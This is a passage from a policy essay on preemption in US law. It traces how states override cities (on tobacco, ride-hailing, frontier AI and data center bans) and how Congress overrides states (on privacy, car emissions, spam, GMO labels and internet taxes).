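CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, counts 23 states with general privacy laws as of November 2026. One state passed such a law in 2018, two in 2021, two in 2022, and seven each in 2023 and 2024. None did in 2025, and Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont did in 2026. Mayer Brown's *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law* (2026) counts 24, probably because it includes Florida, whose law mostly covers companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

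No other state has adopted California's model. Francis found that 18 of the first 19 laws followed the Washington text, and Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) describes the four newest as largely Virginia-style. The 23 laws cover roughly 160 million people, a little under half of the US population, of whom only about 39 million live in California.

EPIC's *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026) harshly criticizes the result. In 2025 EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, helped grade the first 19 laws, and eight got an F and none got an A. Those grades reflect what EPIC wants from a privacy law. ITIF, by contrast, recommends that Congress leave private suits and the single opt-out signal out of a federal law and guarantee companies a chance to fix violations.

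Many of the states that copied Virginia's law have since strengthened it. Colorado and Connecticut added California's broader definition of a sale and the browser signal. ITIF counted 12 states that require companies to honor such a signal, and Vermont's new law makes at least 13. Five states no longer guarantee companies a chance to fix violations. In September 2026, over the advertising industry's opposition, Delaware banned the sale of sensitive data unless the sale is "strictly necessary" for something the customer requested (MediaPost, *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data*, 2026). The amendments also extend the law to companies that hold data on 10,000 residents, down from 35,000 (*State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*). A weak first law did not always stop a state from adopting a stricter one later. But the right of individuals to sue has hardly spread, even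 among states that strengthened their laws in other ways.

### Why federal privacy bills failed

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closest to passing. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2. The bill would have limited the data that companies could collect, which most state laws did not do. It would have displaced most state privacy laws but spared the Illinois biometric act and Californians' right to sue over breaches. Individuals could have sued over many violations, starting two years after the law took effect.

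Both votes against the bill came from California Democrats. The state's governor, attorney general and privacy agency wanted federal law to set minimum protections that states could exceed. They had reason to worry, since Congress had overridden a strict California law on spam email in 2003. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, said the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California's law, and she never brought it to a floor vote. California's 42 House Democrats made up nearly a fifth of the party's House members.

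Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak and objected to its limits on private suits. The bill might have failed in the Senate even if the House had passed it.

In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a fellow Washingtonian and the Republican chair of the House committee, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act. It combined broad preemption with a stronger right to sue. Quinlan (2026) notes in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that it would have preempted even the Illinois biometric act and Washington's health data law. House Republican leaders opposed it, partly because of the right to sue. The drafters then removed its civil rights provisions, which lost them the support of civil rights groups without winning over the leadership. That June, McMorris Rodgers canceled a committee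 vote just before it was due to start, and the bill died.

Republicans on the committee then formed a working group without Democrats in February 2025 and introduced the bill it wrote, the SECURE Data Act, on April 22, 2026. The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, and it has no private right of action. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero report in *SECURE Data Act* that the drafters defend this omission by pointing out that the states' "consensus framework" has no such right either.

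The bill also borrows the states' wording. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), the bill limits data collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes a company discloses. ITIF found the same phrase in 17 of the 21 state laws it compared. Critics say this restricts very little, because a company can disclose a broad purpose and then collect whatever fits it. If Congress passed the bill, the states' most common wording would spread to federal law, but it would also preempt the stricter state versions.

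The bill would set a broad ceiling, preempting any state or local law that "relates to" its provisions. The Supreme Court has read a similar phrase in the airline statute very broadly. At a House hearing in June 2026, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and California's system for deleting data from all data brokers at once. He also said it would invalidate state breach notification laws, which would undo the most successful case of state copying in this field. Supporters answered that more than half the states had no general privacy law and that companies needed one set of rules. Some companies might save less than this suggests, since Bloomberg Government's *Federal Privacy Framework Would Shift Power Back to Companies* (2026) reports that they already follow California's rules everywhere.

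Opponents point to existing federal statutes that set minimum standards and let states go further. *The SECURE Data Act is Not a Serious Piece of Privacy Legislation* cites the laws on medical records, video rentals and electronic communications. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, reintroduced a rival bill in March 2026. Earlier versions of that bill left stronger state laws in place. Neither approach has enough support to pass. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a general privacy law in 2026 was "vanishingly small". Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

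California's resistance explains the failure of federal privacy legislation in 2022 better than its failure in 2024, when Republican leaders objected to private lawsuits. The resistance was especially effective in 2022 because a Californian decided what reached the House floor. A Republican House can ignore California's Democrats, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and California is no longer the only state with a strict law to defend. Mondaq's *Here We Go Again* lists Colorado, Connecticut, Oregon, Minnesota and Maryland among the states whose members of Congress may resist. Members from states with laws close to Virginia's have much less to lose from a federal ceiling, because it would require roughly what their states already require.

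## How states override their own cities

California's officials fought federal bills that would have overridden the state's privacy law, but California has overridden local rules, including some on frontier AI. Many local rules end when a state passes a law reserving the subject to itself.

### Why industries go to the state capitol

State preemption usually starts when a few cities pass a rule and others show interest. The affected companies then face many small fights. Texas, for instance, has more than 1,200 cities. If 300 of them each had a 5% chance of adopting a rule in a given year, the industry could expect about 15 new rules a year, each with its own hearings, definitions and deadlines. One state law can end all of these fights and prevent new ones. Keeping a few lobbyists in the capital is also cheaper than sending someone to every council meeting.

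Some legislatures replace local rules with a statewide standard, while others only forbid cities to act. Suppose a city requires delivery robots to carry $1 million of insurance. If the state cancels that rule and requires $500,000 everywhere, people in the city lose some protection and people in the rest of the state gain some. If the state only bars cities from setting insurance rules, nobody gains any protection. The two approaches can have similar effects, because a statewide standard may be so weak that it changes little.

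### Tobacco

The tobacco industry was open in its internal documents about pursuing state preemption. In a 1994 presentation, later made public, Tina Walls of Philip Morris said the company was "dead serious about achieving pre-emption in all 50 states". Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the industry's Tobacco Institute, explained the reason to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1995: "We could never win at the local level." Crawford said health activists might live next door to the mayor, but they could not compete with his lobbying in the state capital.

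The tobacco industry often sought a weak statewide smoking law with a clause that barred cities from going further. Legislators could then vote for a smoking restriction while blocking stricter local ones. The approach worked less well when voters decided directly. In 1994 Philip Morris and other companies spent millions of dollars on a California ballot measure that would have replaced local smoking ordinances with a weaker state law, and about 71% of voters rejected it.

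At the end of 2004, 19 states barred stricter local smoking rules in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By the end of 2009, 12 did. Most of the states that came off the list had changed their statutes, but in South Carolina the state supreme court ruled that the law had never barred local rules. Illinois repealed its ban on stricter local rules in 2005. Chicago restricted smoking that December, and a statewide ban on smoking in workplaces and indoor public places took effect in 2008.

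The CDC also found that state bans on local rules about tobacco advertising and sales to young people hardly changed between 2000 and 2010. Preemption therefore delayed local smoking rules in some states and blocked other tobacco rules for much longer. States repealed their bans on local smoking rules after decades of research on secondhand smoke and organized campaigns by health groups, support that few technology rules have.

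### Ride-hailing, broadband and driverless cars

Ride-hailing companies won state preemption much faster. Colorado passed the first state ride-hailing law in 2014. The National League of Cities, which represents local governments, counted 37 states that limited local regulation of ride-hailing in 2017 and 41 in 2018.

Texas overrode Austin's fingerprint requirement for ride-hailing drivers after the city's voters had upheld it. The city council adopted the requirement in December 2015. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a ballot measure to replace it, lost the vote in May 2016, and stopped operating in the city. A year later Governor Greg Abbott signed a law that moved regulation of the companies to the state. The law requires a state permit and background checks but no fingerprints, and both companies returned to Austin.

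A state can also extend a city's rule to the whole state. Seattle set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers in 2020. In 2022 Washington State set minimum pay statewide, with higher rates for trips in Seattle, and took away most of other cities' power to set their own rules. Uber, Lyft and a drivers' union all supported the law. Drivers in Spokane, which had never passed a pay standard, are now covered by the state's, but the city can't raise it.

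State limits on municipal broadband usually left residents with less than that. Some cities built their own internet networks because private companies offered slow or expensive service, and cable and telephone companies asked legislatures to stop them. North Carolina restricted city networks in 2011, three years after the city of Wilson opened one. These laws limited what a city could build without requiring private companies to serve the same people. Supporters wanted to protect taxpayers from failed projects, and some projects did fail. Provo, Utah, borrowed $39 million for a network that it sold to Google for $1 in 2013.

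At the peak, about 20 states restricted municipal broadband. By 2024 the number had fallen to 16, after Arkansas, Washington, Colorado and Minnesota removed or loosened their limits. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission tried to override the laws in Tennessee and North Carolina, but a federal appeals court ruled the next year that Congress had not clearly given the agency power to interfere with a state's control of its cities.

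States often restricted local rules on driverless cars before cities had passed any. Tennessee barred local bans on the cars in 2015, and Texas, Illinois, Nevada and North Carolina limited local rules in 2017. The Texas law forbade any local "regulation related to the operation of an automated motor vehicle", while the state required little more than insurance, a recording device and the ability to obey traffic laws. Texas did not require companies to get state authorization for commercial driverless service until it passed another law in 2025. During those eight years, a Texas city with a complaint about the cars could do little except ask the company to make changes.

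In California, state agencies, not cities, have the power to grant and suspend permits for driverless cars. In August 2023 the state's utilities commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, although city officials had complained that the cars blocked fire crews. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle, and the state's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits.

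### The clauses in the frontier AI laws

California and Illinois preempted local rules on frontier AI early, as states had done with driverless cars. The same statutes created state duties for developers, so a state standard applies instead. Neither state seems to have been responding to an existing ordinance.

California's SB 53 preempts local laws adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that are "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and concern their "management of catastrophic risk". San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, therefore can't require them to submit a safety plan to a city office. SB 53 doesn't stop the city from banning chatbots in its own departments, regulating AI in hiring, or blocking the construction of a data center.

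Illinois's SB 315, enacted as *Public Act 0538*, makes the regulation of "artificial intelligence frontier models" an "exclusive power and function of the State". This clause covers more than California's because it has no starting date and doesn't mention catastrophic risk. If Chicago required warnings for children on chatbots that run on frontier models, a company could argue that the city was regulating those models. California's clause probably wouldn't affect the same ordinance in Los Angeles, because the warnings have little to do with catastrophic risk.

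Summaries sometimes overstate the scope of both clauses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes them as preempting local regulation of AI in general. LegiPlex, a legislative database, describes California's clause as covering any later local law on frontier developers, omitting its limit to catastrophic risk. Neither clause, as written, covers a city rule about a simple résumé-scoring program.

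Illinois cities could not easily have stopped the state from overriding them. The state constitution's three-fifths requirement doesn't apply when the state takes over a power itself, so the constitutional provision that SB 315 cites requires only an ordinary majority. New York's frontier AI law doesn't mention local rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If New York City passed its own frontier AI rules, a court would have to decide whether the state meant to allow them.

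### Right-to-compute laws

"Right to compute" laws restrict government rules on computing without naming a particular kind of rule. Montana enacted the first in April 2025. It requires government limits on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Courts normally reserve a test this strict for limits on rights such as free speech, and governments often fail it.

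The Local Solutions Support Center (LSSC), which campaigns against state preemption, tracked 12 bills in nine states as of late April 2026 in *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*. Five of the bills would create a right to compute, two in New Hampshire and one each in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. Most drew on a model from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council. The bills typically cover any local law, fee, condition or test that restricts AI.

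These laws threaten local rules without setting a safety standard to replace them. They don't cancel a local rule automatically, since someone has to challenge it in court, where the city can try to justify it. A right in an ordinary statute limits cities more than the legislature, because a later legislature can exempt its own laws. One of the New Hampshire proposals would have put the right in the state constitution, where the legislature couldn't override it, but it failed. A data center developer could argue that a right to use computers protects it from a local ban, but it is unclear whether the right extends that far.

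### Data center bans and pauses

Data centers are the main current test of whether states will override their cities. These buildings house the computers on which companies train and run AI models, and they can use as much electricity as a city. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first cities to halt their construction for a year, according to News From The States. Many other cities soon did the same.

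Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 local bans and pauses since 2023, most of them adopted in 2026. KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) put the count at nearly 500 towns, cities and counties by October. If the two counts are comparable, the number grew by more than half in about three months. By contrast, about 21 local governments banned police use of facial recognition in four years.

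Other counts differ widely. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) listed 632 jurisdictions in September, based on records of local meetings that the company GatherGov collects and sells. *Moratorium Nation* (2026) found 222 communities in 30 states by April, but that figure includes pauses on solar farms, wind turbines and batteries. Some totals also include pauses that have expired. In Georgia alone, almost 40 local governments have approved a pause, according to a Georgia Tech tracker cited in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

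Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reports that most of these measures pause new construction while officials write zoning rules. Some also bar existing data centers from expanding, a restriction that AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* recommends to campaigners. Permanent bans are rarer. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved one with 88% support, the first such ban adopted by popular vote, according to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026). These measures don't regulate what an AI model does, and a company refused in one town can build in another.

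Data centers bring noise, water use and higher power bills to people who live nearby, and those people can see which official approved the project. Cities already control land use, so a council doesn't need new expertise or a new agency to reject a data center. LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) reports that at least 26 California measures on data centers were passed or proposed between June and October 2026, and links them to frustration with the pace of state regulation.

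The industry has the usual reason to seek state preemption, which is that lobbying hundreds of local governments is complicated, as Aton notes. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that several states have limited local power over data centers. West Virginia bars its counties and cities from limiting data centers "in any way", and its legislature cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. But other states protected local power or adopted their own restrictions.

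| State | What happened | Effect on local governments |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | A law forbids local limits on data centers | They can't refuse one |
| South Dakota, March 2026 | A law forbids the state to override local data center ordinances | They can still ban them |
| Maine, April 2026 | The legislature passed a statewide pause and the governor vetoed it | No change |
| Florida, May 2026 | A law reaffirms local power to refuse | They can still refuse |
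| New York, July 2026 | The governor paused state permits for centers above 50 megawatts for up to a year | Those that want a large center must wait |
| Texas, August 2026 | The governor paused new grid connections for data centers until an audit is done | Those that want a center may have to wait |
| Pennsylvania, August 2026 | The governor made state permits depend on prior local approval | They gain what is close to a veto |

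The South Dakota legislature rejected proposals to offer the data center industry incentives before it passed restrictions (Haiar, 2026, *Data center restrictions signed into South Dakota law*). One provision of Florida's law helps developers by letting local governments sign agreements that keep a proposed center secret for up to a year (WUSF, 2026).

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, supported a pause but wanted an exemption for a project at a former mill in Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. New York then became the first state with a statewide pause. Its legislature had already passed a bill in June with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts, according to a North Dakota Legislature memo. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that a bill with stringent rules was still on its way to Governor Kathy Hochul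 in early December. Legislators in 15 states had introduced bills for a pause, according to the North Dakota memo.

About 11% of the bills for the 2026 sessions would introduce or increase incentives for data centers, down from about 32% in an earlier set (Bernard, 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*).

Public opinion probably explains much of the difference from ride-hailing. Many people in Austin wanted Uber back, while 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area, according to a Gallup poll that McGuireWoods cites. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) notes that states have overridden local limits on housing, but argues that they are unlikely to do the same for something so unpopular. But tobacco companies were also unpopular by the 1990s, and they still won preemption in many legislatures.

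States may still override the data center bans. Many of the bans came in the summer and fall of 2026, after most legislatures had finished their regular sessions, so legislators will get their first full chance to respond in 2027. Texas is a likely place for a conflict. Collins (2026) reported in *Zoning authority could be the answer to data center woes* that San Marcos became the first city there to ban data centers, but that state legislation could interfere with the ban. A 2023 Texas law already bars cities from making rules in whole areas of state law, such as labor and finance, unless the state expressly allows it.

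Texas counties have less power than Texas cities. A proposed pause on data centers in Hood County failed after a state senator threatened legal action and said the county lacked the authority, News From The States reported. Arauz Peña (2026), in *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*, describes similar challenges from developers. Even without a new state law, a letter or a lawsuit can stop a small county that can't afford a long case.

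### The federal response to the data center bans

President Trump supports data centers but has not overridden the local bans. His executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025) speeds up federal permits and leaves local zoning in place. In August 2026 Trump wrote that communities that reject data centers will "end up being backwards and poor". Overcash (2026) argued in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the president already has the legal tools to override state pauses.

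Congress came closer to overriding these rules in 2025. The House's ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws would also have covered data center rules, according to the Center for American Progress Action, which opposed it. By 2026 some House Republicans wanted to protect local control. Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania introduced a bill in June to shield local governments from developers' lawsuits when they reject a data center, according to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026). In August Tom Barrett of Michigan introduced the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would forbid federal preemption of state and local siting decisions on land the federal government doesn't own.

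Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez brought the local policy to Congress with a bill to pause new data centers nationwide. The bill that advanced, which the House passed in September, was much milder and was meant to protect households from data centers' energy costs (CBS News, *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*).

### One state rule or local choice

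Supporters of state preemption argue that companies can't follow a different rule in every town. This argument is strong in the case of driverless cars, which may cross several city limits in one trip. It is weaker for data centers, which stay in one place and already have to meet local building rules. It was also weak for smoking in restaurants, since a chain could allow smoking in one town and ban it in the next.

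A second argument for letting the state decide is that a city's choice affects people outside it. A town that accepts a data center may collect the taxes while households across the region pay for new power lines, and a town that refuses one may push it onto a poorer neighbor. Both effects are reasons for the state to make the decision, but neither settles whether it should allow the center. A state can also restrict development that local officials want. A Georgia bill would have stopped local governments from permitting data centers until December 2028. In Utah, the Box Elder County commission voted unanimously for a 40,000-acre center, which a statewide pause like New York's could have delayed.

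Opponents of preemption say that people should be able to refuse something that will change the place they live. They also argue that local rules produce evidence. Cities showed that restaurants could survive smoking limits, and legislatures that barred such limits early prevented their own cities from testing them. A state can keep some of this benefit by setting a minimum standard that cities can exceed, as many states later did with smoking.

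The case for local control is weaker for frontier AI. A city has little ability to evaluate a model, and most of the people a catastrophe could harm live elsewhere. A city experiment would also produce little evidence about such rare events. But the harm from a catastrophe would cross state lines too, so the spillover argument for letting California and Illinois override their cities also supports letting Congress override both states.

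## When Congress overrides the states, and what each side gets

Industries that have fought federal regulation sometimes ask for it once states begin to regulate them. They want a federal ceiling, while supporters of regulation want protection for people in every state, so the two sides may be able to make a deal. Congress has sometimes replaced state laws with a national standard, and sometimes with something weaker or nothing at all.

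### Why an industry asks for federal rules

Elliott, Ackerman and Millian (1985) made this argument in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution*. They traced the first major federal air pollution laws partly to the car and soft coal industries, which faced state laws that were inconsistent and getting stricter. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, named the idea "defensive preemption theory" and applied it to climate policy.

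When no state regulates, a company usually prefers that Congress not regulate either. Once a few states act and others seem likely to follow, the company can no longer expect to avoid regulation, and a single federal rule may look better than a growing number of state ones. Supporters of regulation also turn to Congress, because the state laws cover only part of the country. DeShazo and Freeman call this overlap in interests the "regulatory sweet spot".

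Suppose a company would spend $10 million to comply with a federal rule and $4 million to comply with each state's rule. It will prefer the federal rule if it expects at least three states to regulate, since complying with three state rules would cost $12 million. It may start lobbying when only one state has acted, if it expects two others to follow. But the federal rule replaces the state costs only if it is a ceiling. Under a floor, the company could spend the $10 million and still face stricter state rules.

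If a company can cheaply follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, differences between states cost it little, and it probably wants a federal law because it finds that rule too strict. It can still complain of a patchwork, so the complaint alone doesn't show whether a company objects to the differences or to the strictness.

The theory would be less convincing if an industry sought a federal ceiling before any state had acted, if it ignored Congress while strict state laws multiplied, or if Congress regulated despite the industry's united opposition. It would also be less convincing if Congress was already working on a bill when a state acted, because the state may then have affected only the timing.

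Even when industry wants a federal law, as the theory predicts, Congress may not pass one. In 2007 DeShazo and Freeman expected a federal climate law with a cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. The federal privacy bills also failed, although companies and privacy advocates both wanted a national law.

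Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, offers a different explanation of why Congress takes over. By 1970 the older industrial states were already cleaning up their air, and their factories risked losing business to competitors in states with looser rules. A federal minimum imposed similar costs on those competitors, so industry and workers in the polluted states supported it alongside environmentalists. The restaurant owners who wanted their city's smoking rule extended to the whole state had a similar motive. Johnston argues that climate legislation failed because most states relied on coal or natural gas for electricity and would have lost out, at least at first.

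The two theories may apply to different kinds of regulation. A factory operates in one state, so its owner benefits when Congress makes other states match that state's rules. A carmaker sells the same model in many states and benefits when Congress stops them from setting different rules.

### Car emissions and California's waiver

California began regulating car emissions almost a decade before the federal government started work on a national program. In 1965 Congress authorized federal standards for new cars, after a health official told senators that designing engines for a different standard in each state would drive a manufacturer mad. Congress did not yet expressly bar state standards. By 1967 California had its own, and several other states were preparing to follow, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

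The carmakers then asked for a single national standard. The major companies supported federal controls to head off varying state ones, according to an article published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. Congress agreed in 1967 and barred states from setting or enforcing their own emission standards for new vehicles.

The auto industry failed to get the federal ban on state vehicle emission standards applied to California, according to Stanford's *California's vehicle emissions fight continues 50-year struggle*. California's members of Congress won an exception by pointing to the state's severe smog and its early work on the problem. The federal government had to waive the ban, under certain conditions, for any state that had adopted emission standards before March 30, 1966, which only California had done.

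Congress made the exception more useful in 1977. Until then, each California standard had to be at least as protective as the matching federal one. But an engine change that reduces one pollutant can increase another, so Congress let California judge whether its standards as a whole were at least as protective as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may refuse a waiver only if it finds that California's judgment was arbitrary, that the state doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards are inconsistent with certain federal requirements.

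In the same year, Congress let other states adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly and gave carmakers at least two years' notice. A 1990 amendment stopped those states from doing anything that would force manufacturers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the California and the federal versions. More than a dozen states have adopted California's standards. The arrangement lets a strict rule spread while limiting carmakers to two sets of standards.

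Congress left states less authority over small engines, such as those in lawn mowers. In 2003 it barred every state except California from setting emission standards for them, and it did not let other states adopt California's.

The public got much cleaner cars. The EPA estimates that new cars emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did. Federal and California standards both contributed, and it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

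California's power still depends on federal permission, which has become easier to withdraw. In 2025 the EPA sent three waivers to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber cancel a recent federal regulation. Cancellation also stops the agency from issuing a substantially similar regulation unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. One waiver covered California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, and the other two covered trucks. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from the state's rules. The Senate voted 51–44 to cancel the waiver for cars, too few votes to overcome a filibuster on an ordinary bill. President Trump signed the resolutions canceling all three waivers on June 12.

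California and ten other states sued that day. They argue that a waiver is a decision on one state's request, not a regulation, so the act doesn't apply. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had reached the same conclusion about these waivers, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. On February 19, 2026, the court heard arguments on whether to dismiss the case, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards*. *Crippled by the CRA* calls this use of the act novel and controversial.

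Supporters of the cancellation say California never had the authority to make these rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate pulls plug on California's gas car ban* argues that a federal fuel economy statute already bars state rules "related to" fuel economy, and that a requirement to sell electric cars is such a rule.

In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four older waivers, including one from 2009. Federal judge Beryl Howell blocked the move on September 2 and ordered the agency to restore the earlier situation as far as it could (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*). The states' suit over the first three waivers was still pending then.

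The 1967 law gave carmakers uniformity as part of a federal program to reduce pollution. But when Congress canceled California's stricter rules in 2025, it did not adopt stricter national ones, and federal policy was making it easier to sell gasoline cars.

### Spam

California's governor signed a law against spam email on September 23, 2003. It required advertisers to get people's consent before emailing them, and it let people sue both the sender and the advertiser. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004.

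One state's law could disrupt the whole industry because an email address doesn't show where its owner lives. NetCreations, a company that managed mailing lists, began removing every address that it could link to California or whose state it didn't know. Its president said the new law would have made the business illegal if it were based in California. Three groups representing online marketers and advertisers lobbied for a milder federal law to override the state ones, as InternetNews' *Marketers to Ask Feds to Quash California Anti-Spam Law* reported that fall.

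The Senate passed a bill 97–0 in October, but its passage in the House was uncertain, according to Chief Marketer's *California Nightmare*. President Bush signed the final version, the CAN-SPAM Act, on December 16, twelve weeks after California's governor had signed the state law. *Spam Gets Canned* (Archie, 2003) attributes the speed to marketers who wanted Congress to act before California's deadline. Congress had considered spam bills since at least 2001, so California probably affected when Congress acted more than whether it took up the subject.

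The federal CAN-SPAM Act overrides state laws written for commercial email, except where they forbid falsity or deception. Thirty-six states had spam laws, according to *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act* (Ford 2005). California and Delaware lost their consent requirements, which were the strictest. Washington State kept its law because it dealt only with false and deceptive messages, according to *Federal Law* (Washington State Attorney General's Office). States could also still apply laws that weren't specifically about email.

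The act gave people in every state the right to opt out of further messages from a sender. It also banned forged sender information and misleading subject lines, and required advertisers to include a postal address. Government officials and internet providers enforce it, but individuals cannot sue under it. State attorneys general opposed the bill because they thought it had too many loopholes and would be hard to enforce.

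The act had little effect at first. Ford cites a security company's test of 250,000 messages seven months after the act took effect, in which only 1% of the spam complied. California's law might not have worked better, because many spammers forged their addresses, took over other people's computers or operated from abroad, which would have made the state law hard to enforce too. But Californians lost the chance to sue the advertisers, who are easier to find because they have to collect payment from customers.

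### Labels on genetically modified food

In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on food produced with genetic engineering from July 1, 2016. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws, but theirs would take effect only if enough nearby states joined them. So in 2016 the "patchwork" that food companies complained about was one state's requirement, although more might have followed.

The food industry first tried to avoid mandatory labels. It sued Vermont in 2014, but a judge refused to block the state's labeling law while the case continued. In July 2015 the House passed a bill to override state labeling laws and leave labels voluntary. In March 2016 a similar bill fell short of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate.

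Several companies then prepared to follow Vermont's rule across the country. General Mills said that month that it would label products nationwide because it couldn't label them for one state without raising costs for customers everywhere. Vermont has fewer than 650,000 people, so even a small state can produce the "California effect" when companies can't easily supply it separately.

With the July deadline approaching, Senate negotiators agreed to replace Vermont's requirement with a mandatory federal one. President Obama signed the law on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's had taken effect. The federal law overrode state labeling rules at once but gave the Department of Agriculture two years to write the federal ones. The department published them in December 2018, and companies did not have to comply until January 1, 2022.

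The federal law eventually gave shoppers across the country a right to information that only Vermonters had briefly had, but it was weaker than Vermont's. Vermont required words on the package, while the federal law let companies use words, a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The department's 2018 rules also left out many highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, if tests could no longer detect modified genetic material in them. Vermont could fine a company up to $1,000 a day for each product, whereas the federal law gave the department no power to fine companies or order a recall.

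The difference between the failed Senate bill and the one that passed shows how much the terms depend on who can block a bill. Companies wanted a federal limit on state labeling rules before they had to change their packaging, but it couldn't pass without votes from senators who supported labels, and those senators used their votes to make disclosure mandatory. By contrast, no senator voted against the spam bill, which dropped California's main protection.

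### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

In October 1998 Congress barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It also barred taxes that singled out online commerce or applied twice to the same online sale. About ten states already taxed monthly internet fees, and internet companies and their supporters in Congress warned that thousands of state and local governments could do the same.

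The act did not exempt online shopping from ordinary sales taxes. Many online sellers did not collect those taxes because of a separate Supreme Court ruling about companies with no physical presence in a state. The Court overturned that ruling in 2018.

Congress presented the three years as time to work out a lasting policy, and set up a commission to recommend one. The commission reported in 2000 but lacked the two-thirds majority needed for formal recommendations. Congress renewed the bar in 2001, 2004 and 2007, then several times for shorter periods, and made it permanent in February 2016. States that had taxed access before 1998 could continue at first, but the last of them had to stop in mid-2020.

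Customers saved money, and states lost revenue. On a $60 monthly bill, a 6% tax would cost a customer $43.20 a year. Congress did not compensate the states or replace their taxes with a federal one.

This is probably the closest precedent for a moratorium on state AI laws, because Congress stopped states from legislating for a set period without regulating the subject. It also shows that a temporary bar can become permanent. Each time the bar came up for renewal, letting it expire looked like allowing a tax increase. Companies that had operated without state AI laws for several years would likewise have a strong reason to lobby for an extension.

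But the tax act is a weak precedent for a broad AI moratorium. It covered a few kinds of tax and initially spared existing ones, whereas the 2025 House moratorium would have reached virtually any state or local law on AI, as Bullock notes. A state that can't tax internet access can raise the money some other way, but if it can't enforce a law on dangerous AI models, it may have no other way to provide the same protection. A later Congress also can't undo harm that happens while the law is blocked.

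Expiration dates also make a moratorium easier for opponents to end, because supporters have to find the votes for each renewal. Congress eventually renewed the tax bar every time, but it lapsed for 13 months after November 2003 while members argued over its scope.

### Cambridge pauses DNA research

Congress may also debate a local rule and then leave it alone. In the 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that they might accidentally create a new disease. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1 for the least risky experiments to P4 for the most dangerous. The guidelines covered NIH-funded research but not private companies.

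Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci opposed the plan, and scientists argued against one another at crowded public hearings. In July 1976 the city council called for a three-month pause on P3 and P4 experiments, and later extended the pause. Less risky work could continue.

The city appointed a review board of residents to decide whether the research would endanger public health. Its members included a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and a former mayor, but nobody who worked with recombinant DNA. They spent about 100 hours on hearings and discussion, visited laboratories and had scientists from each side question one another. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing P3 research with extra safeguards.

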